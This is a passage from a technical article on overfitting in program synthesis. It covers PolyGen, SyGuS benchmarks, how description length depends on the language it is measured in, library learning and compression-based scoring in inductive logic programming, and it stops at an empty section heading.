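Ji and colleagues also object to information gain, because a condition with positive gain can make the program larger. They describe a task with three inputs and nine examples, three for each of the terms *x* + 1, *y* + 1 and *z* + 1. The condition *x* ≥ 0 splits the examples into a group of four, two of which belong to *x* + 1, and a group of five, one of which belongs to *x* + 1. The gain is positive because the terms' shares within each group are less even than before. But each group still contains examples of all three terms, so the solver has to separate the terms twice, which roughly doubles the size of the program.

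The gain in this example is only 0.07 bits, while the first condition of the target program, *x* + *y* ≥ 1, has a gain of 0.68. EUSolver would therefore choose *x* ≥ 0 only if it had not yet found a better condition. A more serious rival is *z* ≥ 1, which is shorter than *x* + *y* ≥ 1 and has the same gain. With two further tests on *z*, it leads to a program that fits all nine examples:

if *z* ≥ 1 then (if *z* = 2 then *x* + 1 else *z* + 1) else (if *z* ≥ −1 then *y* + 1 else *z* + 1).

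This program has the right terms and as many conditions as the target, but it is a spurious rule. For the input (5, 0, 1), it returns 2 instead of the correct output, 6.

Probably no fast method of choosing conditions can keep programs small in every language. Ji and colleagues use a 1995 result by Hancock and others on learning decision trees to show that a unifier that runs in polynomial time and always meets the Occam condition can exist only if NP = RP. That would mean randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

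### How PolyGen limits the number of parts

Ji and colleagues designed PolyGen by working out how small the parts of a program must be for the whole to meet the Occam condition. Let *s* be the size of the target and *n* the number of examples. Suppose the terms have a total size of at most *s*^*a* × *n*^*b*, and the unifier turns terms of total size *S* into a program of size at most *S*^*d* × *n*^*e*. Leaving out constant factors, the program's size then grows with the number of examples no faster than *n*^(*bd* + *e*), so the solver meets the condition if *bd* + *e* is below 1. Because the bound on the terms applies to their total size, a solver has to limit their number as well as their individual sizes.

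PolyGen's term solver starts with a low cap *k* on the number of terms and raises it when the search fails. If *k* terms can cover all the examples, at least one of them must cover 1/*k* or more of the examples. PolyGen draws small random samples of the examples and finds the simplest linear expression that fits each sample. It rejects any expression that is right on less than 1/*k* of all the examples. When an expression passes this test, PolyGen removes the examples it covers and repeats the search on the rest with a cap of *k* − 1.

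In the task with nine examples, a cap of three terms requires the first term to fit at least three examples. The constant 5 fits only one, so PolyGen rejects it. The best term fits both examples in a sample of two with probability at least 1/9. PolyGen draws 18 such samples, so the probability that the best term fits both examples in none of them is at most 12%. On the *x* + 1 task, a cap of one term rules out every constant once there are two different examples.

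PolyGen's unifier uses a decision list instead of a tree. The list has the form "if *c*₁ then *t*₁, else if *c*₂ then *t*₂", and so on. A list of *m* terms therefore needs only *m* − 1 conditions, but these may have to be more complicated than those in a tree. PolyGen builds each condition by joining simple comparisons with "and", then joining several such groups with "or" if necessary.

To build a group, PolyGen collects the comparisons that are true on every example the group should accept. It then must choose a few that together exclude every example the condition should reject. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A greedy method repeatedly takes the comparison that excludes the most remaining examples relative to its size. The result is at most ln *n* + 1 times the smallest possible size, where *n* is the number of examples to exclude, a factor that grows far more slowly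 than *n*.

With these changes, PolyGen is an Occam solver, although its search can take exponential time in the worst case. The proven bound on program size is very loose, since it grows faster than the 16th power of the target's size. Ji and colleagues attribute this to rare worst cases. Their experiments provide the evidence that PolyGen needs few examples in practice.

### Results on 100 benchmarks

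Ji and colleagues compared PolyGen with three other solvers on 100 integer tasks, with a two-minute limit per run. ESolver always returns the smallest consistent program. Euphony is a version of EUSolver that uses learned probabilities to guide its search. The solvers received counterexamples from an oracle in one set of runs and random examples in the other. The table gives the number of examples each solver needed as a multiple of PolyGen's number, averaged over the tasks that both it and PolyGen solved.

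| Solver | Solved with counterexamples | Examples needed | Solved with random examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGen | 97 | 1.00 | 93 | 1.00 |
| ESolver | 9 | 0.97 | 9 | 1.07 |
| EUSolver | 67 | 2.42 | 65 | 1.65 |
| Euphony | 54 | 2.39 | 53 | 1.12 |

These ratios leave out the tasks that only PolyGen solved, where the other solvers probably generalize worst. When the researchers estimated lower bounds for those tasks, the ratios for random examples rose to at least 3.3 for both EUSolver and Euphony.

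The largest reported difference is on maximum segment sum, the largest total of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The solver has to find a program that computes the answer for a whole list from six numbers describing its two halves. The best run lies in the left half, in the right half, or across the join, so the program needs three terms. EUSolver used 393 examples to find it, and PolyGen used 10.

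CVC4, which is based on a theorem prover, did far worse on an easier task. After 300 random examples of the maximum of three numbers, its program was wrong on more than 97% of inputs. If the inputs ranged from −50 to 50, as in the main experiments, a program that always returned 50 would be wrong on 97.1% of them. CVC4 therefore seems to have learned almost nothing that applied beyond its examples. PolyGen found a fully correct program after an average of 12.2 examples.

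The researchers also put EUSolver's components into PolyGen one at a time. With EUSolver's unifier, PolyGen needed 1.64 times as many counterexamples, or 1.31 times as many random examples. With EUSolver's term solver, it needed 1.15 times as many counterexamples, or 0.96 times as many random examples, though it solved about 20 fewer tasks. A surplus of constants, as in the *x* + 1 example, therefore seems mainly to have slowed synthesis on these benchmarks, while poor conditions did more to increase the number of examples needed.

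Ji and colleagues explain that an example shows only whether a condition should be true or false for that input, but shows the exact integer a term should produce. Random examples can also miss the boundary between two cases. The conditions *x* < 0 and *x* ≤ 0 differ only at 0, one of the 101 integers from −50 to 50.

### What the competition track tested

EUSolver's record in the 2016 SyGuS competition looks much better. In the programming-by-example track, it solved 787 of 852 problems by its developers' count (the organizers put the total at 858), and no other tool solved more than 39. Its developers credit this result partly to EUSolver's ability to generalize from examples.

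The track did not test that ability. In their report on the 2016 competition, Alur and colleagues explain that its problems could specify a function only through input-output examples. The organizers checked that each answer belonged to the grammar and met the problem's constraints. Alur, Fisman and colleagues (2017) confirm in *SyGuS-Comp 2017* that the examples were the only constraints on a program's behaviour. Any program in the grammar that matched the examples therefore counted as a solution, even if it was wrong on every other input.

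Storing the outputs was often impossible, because each grammar contained only the constants that the intended program needed. For a task that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.", the constants were a space and a full stop. But if a grammar allowed conditionals, each branch could contain a different short formula that happened to give the right output for one example.

Ben Khadra (2017), in *E3Solver*, describes a solver that takes the examples one at a time. It finds an expression that fits one example, checks whether that expression also fits others, and moves on to an example that has no expression yet. It then adds conditions to separate examples with different expressions, until it has a tree that fits them all. Ben Khadra notes that with *n* examples the tree can grow to around 2^*n* nodes, which is far larger than a lookup table. E3Solver solved all 750 bit-vector problems in the 2017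 track, half of them in 0.12 seconds or less, but this is no evidence that its programs were right on new inputs.

EUSolver produces the smallest possible program for many problems but very large programs for others. On the 112 problems from the competition's general track that both EUSolver and ESolver solved, EUSolver matched the smallest possible size in 108. But its average program on that track had about 30,600 nodes, compared with 12 to 17 for three other solvers. The organizers caution that EUSolver solved more problems, which may explain the difference. EUSolver evidently finds small programs for easy problems, but ESolver's results can't be used to check how close it comes to the smallest size on harder ones.

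### Choosing parts that the next stage can use

EUSolver's term solver selects terms without regard to how hard they will be to join. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in systems that split a task into successive steps instead of cases. One neural network, the decomposer, predicts the output of the next step, and another, the synthesizer, writes code to produce it. Developers usually train the decomposer to imitate the intermediate outputs of reference programs.

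In one example, the program should turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from each number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The first step should output [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A decomposer trained by imitation predicts [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which is right in three of five places. But no single operation in the language can produce this list, so the synthesizer cannot write a correct step for it.

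Zenkner and colleagues add a reward that trains the decomposer to produce intermediate outputs from which the synthesizer is likely to write the reference program's next step. The synthesizer stays fixed during this training. A task counts as solved only if the final program is also correct on an unseen example, a check that the competition track lacked. The table shows results for DeepCoder, a set of list-processing tasks.

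| | Imitation only | With synthesizer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate output matches the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Synthesizer writes the reference step | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Tasks solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Tasks solved, longer programs than in training | 33.3% | 40.7% |

The reward made the decomposer match the reference outputs much less often, but the system solved more tasks. The reward produced no such gain on RobustFill, a set of text tasks whose steps have a fixed order, so the improvement probably comes from choosing among different ways to divide a task.

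This method works only for the synthesizer used in training, and it needs reference programs. Unlike PolyGen, it does not limit the size or number of the parts, so it offers no guarantee against overfitting.

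## Does description length depend on the language it is measured in?

In the 128-rule grammar used above, *x* + 1 takes 21 bits and a lookup table of nine examples takes 287. These lengths would be different in another language, so a synthesizer that prefers short programs could return a different program. A theorem limits how much the lengths can differ between two general-purpose languages, but the limit is too loose to determine which program is shortest in most programming-by-example tasks.

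### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *s* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *s*. Write *K*₁(*s*) and *K*₂(*s*) for its complexity in two universal languages, which are languages that can express every computable function, as Python and Lisp can. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *s*,

|*K*₁(*s*) − *K*₂(*s*)| ≤ *c*.

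The constant *c* depends on the two languages but not on the string *s*. Putting a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of a Python program that prints *s* gives a Lisp program that prints *s*. This adds the length of the interpreter, whatever *s* is. Converting from Lisp to Python requires a Lisp interpreter written in Python, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. The same argument works for programs that take inputs.

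Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found the theorem independently between 1964 and 1966. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls the measure universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same value. For a file of a million bits, a difference of a few hundred bits matters little.

The constant *c* in the invariance theorem makes a large difference to a program of 20 or 40 tokens. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If *c* is 300 bits, changing the language could lengthen a general rule by 300 bits and shorten a lookup table by 300, so the theorem guarantees that the shorter of the two stays shorter only if their lengths differ by more than 600 bits. If each example adds 35 bits to the table, as in the 128-rule grammar,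 the gap reaches 600 bits about 17 examples after the rule first becomes shorter, which is far more examples than most spreadsheet users type.

The constant can also be far larger than Kolmogorov expected. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that it has no upper limit in general. *LT^2C^2* (2013) adds that for any given sequence, some machine gives it the lowest possible complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to build such a machine by changing an ordinary language so that one very short program stands for a long one that outputs the sequence.

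A language can give a lookup table the one-bit code mentioned earlier by reserving the program 0 for it. Any program that begins with 1 runs the rest of its code as usual. The new language remains universal, and every other program is only one bit longer than before. The theorem still holds because an interpreter for the new language has to contain the table, so *c* is at least about as large as the table.

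Most DSLs are not universal, so for them the theorem gives no limit at all.

### Programs that change places

A much smaller change to a language can reverse the ranking of two programs by length. Suppose a user wants the larger of two numbers and gives the examples (2, 5) → 5 and (7, 2) → 7. In the 128-rule grammar, "if *y* ≤ *x* then *x* else *y*" uses six rules, or 42 bits. The spurious program *x* + *y* − 2 also fits both examples and uses five rules, or 35 bits, so a synthesizer that prefers the shorter program returns the wrong one.

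Adding max to the grammar as a primitive brings the number of rules to 129, so each use of a rule takes 8 bits instead of 7. The spurious program grows to 40 bits, while the correct program becomes max(*x*, *y*), which uses three rules and takes 24 bits. The correct program is now the shorter one, although the examples and the two functions are the same. Adding a primitive for *x* + *y* − 2 instead would have increased the spurious program's advantage.

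Other additions to the language shorten lookup tables. A Python-style dictionary, such as `{3: 4, 8: 9, 12: 13}[x]`, needs three new grammar rules for the lookup, an entry and the end of the list. A lookup table of *n* examples then uses 3*n* + 3 rules, compared with 5*n* − 4 for a chain of conditionals. The table below gives these lengths at 8 bits per rule, along with the length of the 40-step general rule from the crossover calculation.

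| Examples | Chain of conditionals | Dictionary | 40-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88 bits | 96 bits | 320 bits |
| 4 | 128 bits | 120 bits | 320 bits |
| 8 | 288 bits | 216 bits | 320 bits |
| 12 | 448 bits | 312 bits | 320 bits |
| 13 | 488 bits | 336 bits | 320 bits |

The dictionary is the shorter table with four or more examples. It stays shorter than the general rule for up to 12 examples instead of eight.

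Even the size of the alphabet can affect description length. In *Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning*, Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum (2016) give each string program *p* a prior probability proportional to 2^(−|*p*|), where |*p*| is its length in bits under a grammar the designer supplies. One of their tasks has the single example "1/21/2001" → "01". Both the constant "01" and a program that takes the last two characters fit this example.

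In their grammar, each of these programs requires four choices between two options, which take 4 bits. The constant program also needs two characters, and the general program needs two numbers. If a character takes 6 bits and a number takes 4, the constant program is 16 bits long and the general program is 12, which makes the general program 16 times as probable. If the grammar instead allows only digits as characters, at 4 bits each, and a wider range of numbers, at 6 bits each, the lengths are swapped and the constant program is 16 times as probable.

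Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum respond to this kind of ambiguity by randomly sampling many programs that fit the examples, favoring short ones. On 19 text-editing tasks, their sampler generalized about as well as a learner that always chose the shortest program. Its advantage came from offering the user several predictions to choose from. After one example, these included the correct prediction more often than the shortest program produced it.

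### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in ordinary language. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first observed after *t*.

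Which hypothesis is simpler depends on which words the language starts with. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. But Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things observed before *t* that are blue and to all other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" mentions a time.

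*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that the choice of language can determine which of two programs is simpler. After ten zeros, a sequence might continue with zeros or switch to ones. In Python, the program for the first hypothesis is a two-line loop, and the program for the second also needs a counter. Neth points out that a "gruesome" universal machine makes the switching sequence the simpler one. A programmer could get this effect by making "ten zeros, then ones" a primitive of the language. In programming by example, the switching hypothesis is a spurious rule that changes its behaviour just after the last example.

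Solomonoff's theory of prediction weights every program of length L by 2^(−L), so its weights also depend on the language. Its defenders reply that predictions from different universal languages converge as data accumulate. Neth answers that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable and that computable approximations to it do not always converge, so no usable version is guaranteed to converge. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) likewise warns that two priors whose difference is bounded can still give different predictions.

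Convergence would help little with two examples anyway. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that for any short sequence and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. It suggests putting prior knowledge before the data, so that the whole sequence is long enough for the choice of machine to matter little.

Goodman also based his own solution on past use, arguing that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have relied on it in many earlier predictions. A synthesizer can similarly build its language from operations that were useful in earlier tasks.

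### Learning the language from past tasks

In library learning, a system solves a set of tasks, looks for code that the solutions share, and adds that code to the language as new functions. The standard objective is to find the library *L* that minimizes

cost(*L*) + Σ cost(shortest solution to the task, rewritten with *L*), summed over the tasks.

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, illustrate it with three small programs. In ordinary notation, their bodies are:

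- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- for each *x* in a list, 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*)
- 2 × (3 + *x* × (2 + 1))

All three programs contain the pattern 3 + *a* × *b*. Excluding brackets, they have 7, 9 and 9 symbols, 25 in total. If the library defines *f*(*a*, *b*) = 3 + *a* × *b*, each program can replace 3, + and × with *f*, which saves two symbols. The programs then have 19 symbols altogether, and the definition of *f* adds 5, for a total of 24. With only two of the programs, *f* would save 4 symbols but its definition would still add 5, so including it would worsen the objective.

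DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) repeatedly searches for programs that solve its training tasks, compresses the solutions into a library, and trains a neural network to guide the next search. The network learns from the solved tasks and from random programs in the current language.

On list tasks, DreamCoder learned a filter function, then used it to find the largest element, find the *n*th largest, and finally sort a list. The sorting program has five function calls in the learned language and 32 in the original. DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes, while the researchers estimate that a brute-force search in the original language would take more than 10^72 years.

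DreamCoder trained on 128 generated text-editing tasks and was tested on 108 problems from the 2017 SyGuS competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after. With the competition's longer time limit, it solved 84.3%. CVC4, the best entrant, solved 82.4% using a hand-made set of primitives for each problem. As in the competition, a solution only had to reproduce the examples, so these figures show only that the library made programs easier to find.

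DreamCoder compares a vast number of ways to rewrite each solution, which takes a lot of time and memory. Bowers and colleagues built Stitch, a faster tool that constructs the shared function directly. It starts with an empty pattern and fills it in one symbol at a time, tracking where the pattern still matches the programs. The total size of the matching code is an upper limit on what any completed version of the pattern could save. If this limit is less than the best saving found so far, Stitch drops the pattern.

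Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step and usually compressed the programs at least as well. However, it compares code only as written. *AbstractBeam* (2024), which uses Stitch inside another synthesizer, notes that Stitch treats *x* + 1 and 1 + *x* as different patterns.

Bowers and colleagues also tested whether a library compresses programs it was not learned from. They used eight sets of 250 programs that draw objects or build block towers, learned up to ten functions from 80% of each set, and rewrote the remaining 20% with those functions. For programs that draw nuts and bolts, the training programs became 12.0 times smaller and the new ones 11.6 times smaller. The largest relative gap was for bridges, where the training programs became 4.4 times smaller and the new ones 3.8 times smaller. The libraries had therefore captured mostly structure common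 to each domain, and little that was specific to the training programs.

In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) combined Stitch with a language model that proposes programs from a written description of each task. They then froze each system's final library and ran an ordinary search with it, without the language model or the descriptions, so that only the library differed. The table shows the average share of test tasks solved.

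| Library | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 22.0% | 29.1% | 0.9% |
| DreamCoder | 41.6% | 91.6% | 30.6% |
| Compressed from a language model's solutions | 43.0% | 89.6% | 27.3% |
| LILO | 64.3% | 92.6% | 41.1% |

Shorter programs were not always easier for the language model to write. When Grand and colleagues gave it Stitch's functions with labels such as "fn_42", its success rate on text editing fell from 76% to 53%. Adding readable names and descriptions raised it to 63%.

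Researchers have recently questioned compressing whatever solutions a system has already found. Krogmeier and Madhusudan contrast this approach with their own method, which looks for a library in which every task has some solution, without fixing the solutions first. The difference matters for overfitting because building a library by compressing spurious rules makes those rules shorter. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies a learner that must build its library as tasks arrive, without knowing what later tasks will need.

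### When the library contains the answers

A library learned from the examples under test can make a memorizing program look short. Suppose a synthesizer has stored a chain of conditionals for nine examples as a library function *T*. With *T* included, the grammar has 129 rules, so the program *T*(*x*) takes 16 bits and the 40-step rule takes 320. If the synthesizer compares only these two numbers, it will return the memorizing program *T*(*x*).

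One remedy is to count the library as part of the description length. The definition of *T* takes 328 bits, which brings the memorizing program to 344 bits and makes the general rule shorter again. In general, moving code that only one program uses into the library then saves nothing, because the definition is as long as the original code and the call adds more bits.

The penalty for a definition has less effect when several programs share it. DreamCoder keeps up to five solutions for each task, so the same stored answers could appear in all five. To avoid overfitting, both DreamCoder and Stitch discard functions that are useful in only one task. DreamCoder's objective also counts only the best solution to each task. But a table of stored answers can still pass these checks if it fits two nearly identical training tasks.

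Sharing is not always a sign of overfitting, though. LILO's library for text editing includes a list of the five vowels, written as five letters joined by four uses of "or". Because the list takes nine symbols, storing it in the library shortens the total description from the second time a program uses it. The list is a small lookup table, but the tasks require it.

Counting the whole library's length in every task would overcorrect. DreamCoder's list library has around 20 functions, and their combined length could exceed the amount by which they shorten any single task's program. The alternative is to fix the library before looking at the new examples, so that the guarantee from learning theory applies to lengths in the learned language. If functions from other tasks shorten a 280-bit rule to 40 bits, the number of random examples needed for 5% error at 99% confidence falls from about 4,000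 to 647.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) combines the two remedies. It proposes that everyone agree on one minimal reference machine and explicitly account for any knowledge they add to it. An interpreter for a preferred language would count as added knowledge, as would a function that stores the test answers.

Fixing the library early protects against memorized answers only if the earlier tasks did not include the new examples. If they did, *T* may already be in the library, and freezing it keeps the 16-bit program available. A researcher who measures lengths in a learned language therefore has to know which tasks went into it. The same applies when a pretrained language model is used as a code for programs, because the model's training data may contain the test answers.

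## How does inductive logic programming use compression to choose hypotheses?

In inductive logic programming (ILP), the learner starts with a library of background knowledge, usually facts about some domain, and a set of positive and negative examples. It looks for a hypothesis, which is a set of logical rules that, combined with the background knowledge, must imply the positive examples and must not imply the negative ones. The background knowledge does not count towards the hypothesis's length.

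In a family tree, for example, the background might list parents: parent(ann, bob), parent(bob, cleo) and so on. A positive example is grandparent(ann, cleo), and a negative one is grandparent(bob, cleo). The intended hypothesis is

grandparent(*X*, *Y*) ← parent(*X*, *Z*), parent(*Z*, *Y*).

This means that *X* is a grandparent of *Y* if *X* is a parent of some *Z* who is a parent of *Y*. The rule has three literals, one in the head (before the arrow) and two in the body.

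The positive examples are written in the same language as hypotheses, so a list of them is also a valid hypothesis. The list implies every positive example and no negative one, but it implies nothing about anyone else. It is the ILP equivalent of a program that memorizes its examples, and language models sometimes answer rule-learning tasks with the same kind of list. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) notes that such hypotheses are trivial to build, overfit noisy data and become impractically large.

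Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the rule to the list. As Muggleton and De Raedt explain in their 1994 survey of the field, induced rules do not follow from the examples, so they need some other justification, such as probabilistic support. ILP systems have used compression for this purpose since the 1980s.

### Saving literals

Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, defines the Occam compression of a hypothesis *H* that implies the examples *E* as

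|*E*| − |*H*|,

where the bars stand for length in bits. The list of examples has a compression of zero, because there *H* is simply *E*. If the prior probability of a hypothesis is 2^(−|*H*|), a hypothesis that saves *k* bits is 2^*k* times as probable as the list.

Suppose there are ten positive examples and eight negative ones. The grandparent rule covers nine of the positives and none of the negatives. It misses the tenth positive, grandparent(dora, finn), because no parent facts in the background connect the two people, perhaps due to a missing record. The rule plus this one fact has four literals, while the full list of positives has ten. At 10 bits per literal, using the rule and the fact saves 60 bits.

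Progol, the system Muggleton describes, looks for one rule at a time. It takes a positive example, searches for a rule that covers it, removes all the examples the rule covers, and repeats. The score of a rule is

*p* − *n* − (*c* + *h*),

where *p* and *n* are the numbers of positive and negative examples it covers and *c* is the number of literals in its body. The last term, *h*, applies to unfinished rules. A rule for reversing a list, for instance, has to compute an output, and *h* is the smallest number of further literals that could connect this output to the input.

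Adding a literal never increases the number of examples a rule covers, so *p* − (*c* + *h*) is an upper limit on the score of every longer version of the rule. Progol drops a rule when this limit is zero or less. It stops when it has a rule that covers no negative examples, scores above zero, and scores at least as high as the limit for every rule still to be explored.

The grandparent rule scores 9 − 2 = 7, but it saves only six literals, because it replaces nine with three. The score is one higher because *c* leaves out the head. Every rule gains this extra point, so the same rule still ranks first, but a rule that saves nothing can now pass the test of scoring above zero. For example, a fact that covers one example scores 1, although it replaces one literal with one literal.

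If no rule passes, Progol reports "no compression" and keeps the example as a fact. On the family data, it would store grandparent(dora, finn) unless it found another acceptable rule for this pair. Progol's final program can therefore contain memorized examples, one for each positive example it failed to compress.

FOIL, which Quinlan published in 1990, uses compression as a limit on the length of each rule. The bits needed to write a rule's body may not exceed the bits needed to point out the positive examples it covers. For *p* positives in a training set of *N* examples, the limit is

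log₂ *N* + log₂ C(*N*, *p*) bits,

which closely resembles Quinlan and Rivest's code for exceptions. The cost of a body is the sum of the costs of its *k* literals minus log₂ *k*!, since their order does not matter. With 18 examples, a rule that covers nine positives may use 19.7 bits, while a rule that covers one may use 8.3. If each literal costs 5 bits, the two-literal body of the grandparent rule takes 9 bits. This is well within the limit for nine positives, but a rule that covers a single example could have only one literal in its body.

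In *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy* (1992), Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain also count the proofs that derive the examples from a hypothesis. They compare the input and output of a reference Turing machine that generates the examples from the hypothesis and the proofs. Correction codes switch the labels of noisy examples.

### Learning from positive examples only

A learner may see only positive examples, such as correct sentences when it is learning a grammar. The shortest hypothesis is then a rule that is always true, such as grandparent(*X*, *Y*) with no conditions. Muggleton reports that this prevented his earlier system Cigol from learning from positive examples alone. Compression protected Cigol against programs that memorize the examples, but it favoured rules that were far too general.

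His remedy is to penalize generality. Let *g*(*H*) be the probability that *H* covers an instance drawn at random. After *m* positive examples, each hypothesis that covers them all gets a weight proportional to

2^(−|*H*|) × (1 − *g*(*H*))^*m*.

Maximizing this weight is the same as minimizing |*H*| − *m* log₂(1 − *g*(*H*)). A hypothesis that covers everything has *g* = 1 and a weight of zero.

Suppose the family has 20 people of different ages, which makes 380 ordered pairs of different people. In 19 pairs, the first person is a grandparent of the second, so *g* is 0.05 for the correct rule. The spurious rule "*X* is a grandparent of *Y* if *X* is older than *Y*" has two literals and covers half of the pairs. At 10 bits per literal, the encoding lengths are as follows.

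| Positive examples | List of facts | "Older than" rule | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 bits | 22.0 bits | 30.1 bits |
| 3 | 30.0 bits | 23.0 bits | 30.2 bits |
| 10 | 100.4 bits | 30.0 bits | 30.7 bits |
| 11 | 110.5 bits | 31.0 bits | 30.8 bits |

The measure selects the list after two examples, the spurious "older than" rule after three to ten, and the correct rule from the eleventh on. Each example requires one bit under the "older than" rule but only 0.07 bits under the correct rule, so the "older than" rule eventually loses the advantage of being shorter.

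Muggleton proves that if the examples are random and error-free, every hypothesis that covers a different set of instances from the target eventually scores lower than the target as examples are added. The number of examples needed varies from one wrong hypothesis to another, however, and he notes that no finite number is guaranteed to eliminate every hypothesis that is too specific.

### Noisy examples

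For examples with wrong labels, Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, use a simple version of two-part minimum description length, with literals and errors in place of bits:

cost = size + false negatives + false positives.

Size is the number of literals in the hypothesis. False negatives are positive examples it misses, and false positives are negative examples it covers. *HyDI* (2026), which combines ILP with neural networks to classify chemicals, also tests weighting one kind of error by 3. The table applies both cost functions to hypotheses for the family data, none of which covers a negative example.

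| Hypothesis | Literals | Missed positives | Cost | Cost with misses weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| List of ten facts | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Grandparent rule | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Grandparent rule and one fact | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When literals and errors have equal weight, a fact that covers one example adds one literal and removes one error, so the score doesn't change. A list of all the examples therefore scores the same as the empty hypothesis. If each missed example adds 3 points instead, storing it as a fact lowers the score by 2, so the learner should memorize every example its rules don't cover.

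Minimizing errors strictly before size has a similar effect. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) first minimizes the number of misclassified examples and then the number of literals. On the family data, this order selects the rule with the extra fact, even if that fact is a typing error. A language that excludes facts about named people would prevent this.

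Hocquette and colleagues' system, MaxSynth, finds a hypothesis with the lowest cost. It generates small programs, tests them on the examples, and saves the non-recursive ones that cover at least one positive example. An optimization solver then picks the combination of saved programs with the lowest total cost. MaxSynth also rules out programs that cannot be part of the best hypothesis, such as a two-literal rule that covers only one positive example. On one game task with 10% noise, this kind of pruning reduced the number of programs it considered from 21,025 to 136.

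The researchers compared MaxSynth with Popper, which accepts no false positives, and Aleph, which by default ignores the size of a rule. They added noise by randomly relabelling a share of the training examples. The table shows accuracy on test data for some of the 42 tasks.

| Task | Noise | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zendo 2 (guessing a rule about structures) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
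| | 20% | 100% | 58% | 60% |
| Dropk (transforming lists) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| | 20% | 100% | 54% | 50% |
| Coins (learning the rules of a game) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| | 20% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| MD (learning the rules of a game) | 0% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| | 20% | 58% | 68% | 73% |
| Alzheimer toxic (properties of drugs) | Unknown | 74% | 64% | 83% |

MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 tasks, about as accurate on 13 and significantly less accurate on 4. Its largest gains were on tasks with random noise, which Handa and Rinard's synthesizer also handled well.

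### True rules that do not pay for themselves

On the MD task without noise, MaxSynth chose a hypothesis with five literals that missed two training examples, for a total of 7 literals and errors. Popper found one with 11 literals that made no errors in training or testing, for a total of 11. MaxSynth treated the two missed examples as noise, although they were correct. With more than three times as many examples in the same proportions, the shorter hypothesis would miss more than six, and the longer one would have the lower total.

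Too few positive examples cause the same problem. The empty hypothesis gets a one-point penalty per positive example, so even an entirely correct 11-literal hypothesis needs at least 12 positives to beat it. Spreadsheet users typically type one or two examples, so this scoring would rarely favour any general rule.

Other rules compress the examples only in combination. Suppose the background knowledge lists mothers and fathers but has no parent relation. Defining grandparents directly takes four rules, one for each combination of mother and father, with 12 literals in total. A learner could instead invent the relation "parent", define it with two rules of two literals each, and add a three-literal grandparent rule, for a total of seven literals. But a learner that judges each rule separately would reject all three. Neither parent rule covers an example of a grandparent, so each would score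 −1 by Progol's measure, and the grandparent rule covers nothing until "parent" is defined.

Muggleton describes a related difficulty in Cigol, which built rules in steps and accepted a step only if it shortened the program. Learning multiplication as repeated addition required a series of steps, and only the last one made the program shorter. Progol avoids this by scoring larger parts of a rule at once. It starts from the most specific rule that its language allows for one example and searches among that rule's generalizations. But it still adds rules to the program one by one, and Hocquette and colleagues point out that such greedy learners, including FOIL, may miss the program with the best overall score.

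MaxSynth minimizes the cost of the whole program, but recursion and invented relations limit how it can combine smaller programs. Suppose a property *f* of lists has the positive examples [1, 3], [3, 0] and [3, 1]. In one program, *f* holds for lists that start with 1, which covers [1, 3]. In another, *f* holds for lists that start with 0 and for any list whose remainder after the first element has property *f*, which covers [3, 0]. Together they also cover [3, 1], which neither covers alone. The solver that combines programs only adds up what each one covers separately, so MaxSynth does not give it recursive programs or programs with invented relations. MaxSynth can learn these only by generating them whole, which becomes harder as they get longer.

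### Comparing the measures

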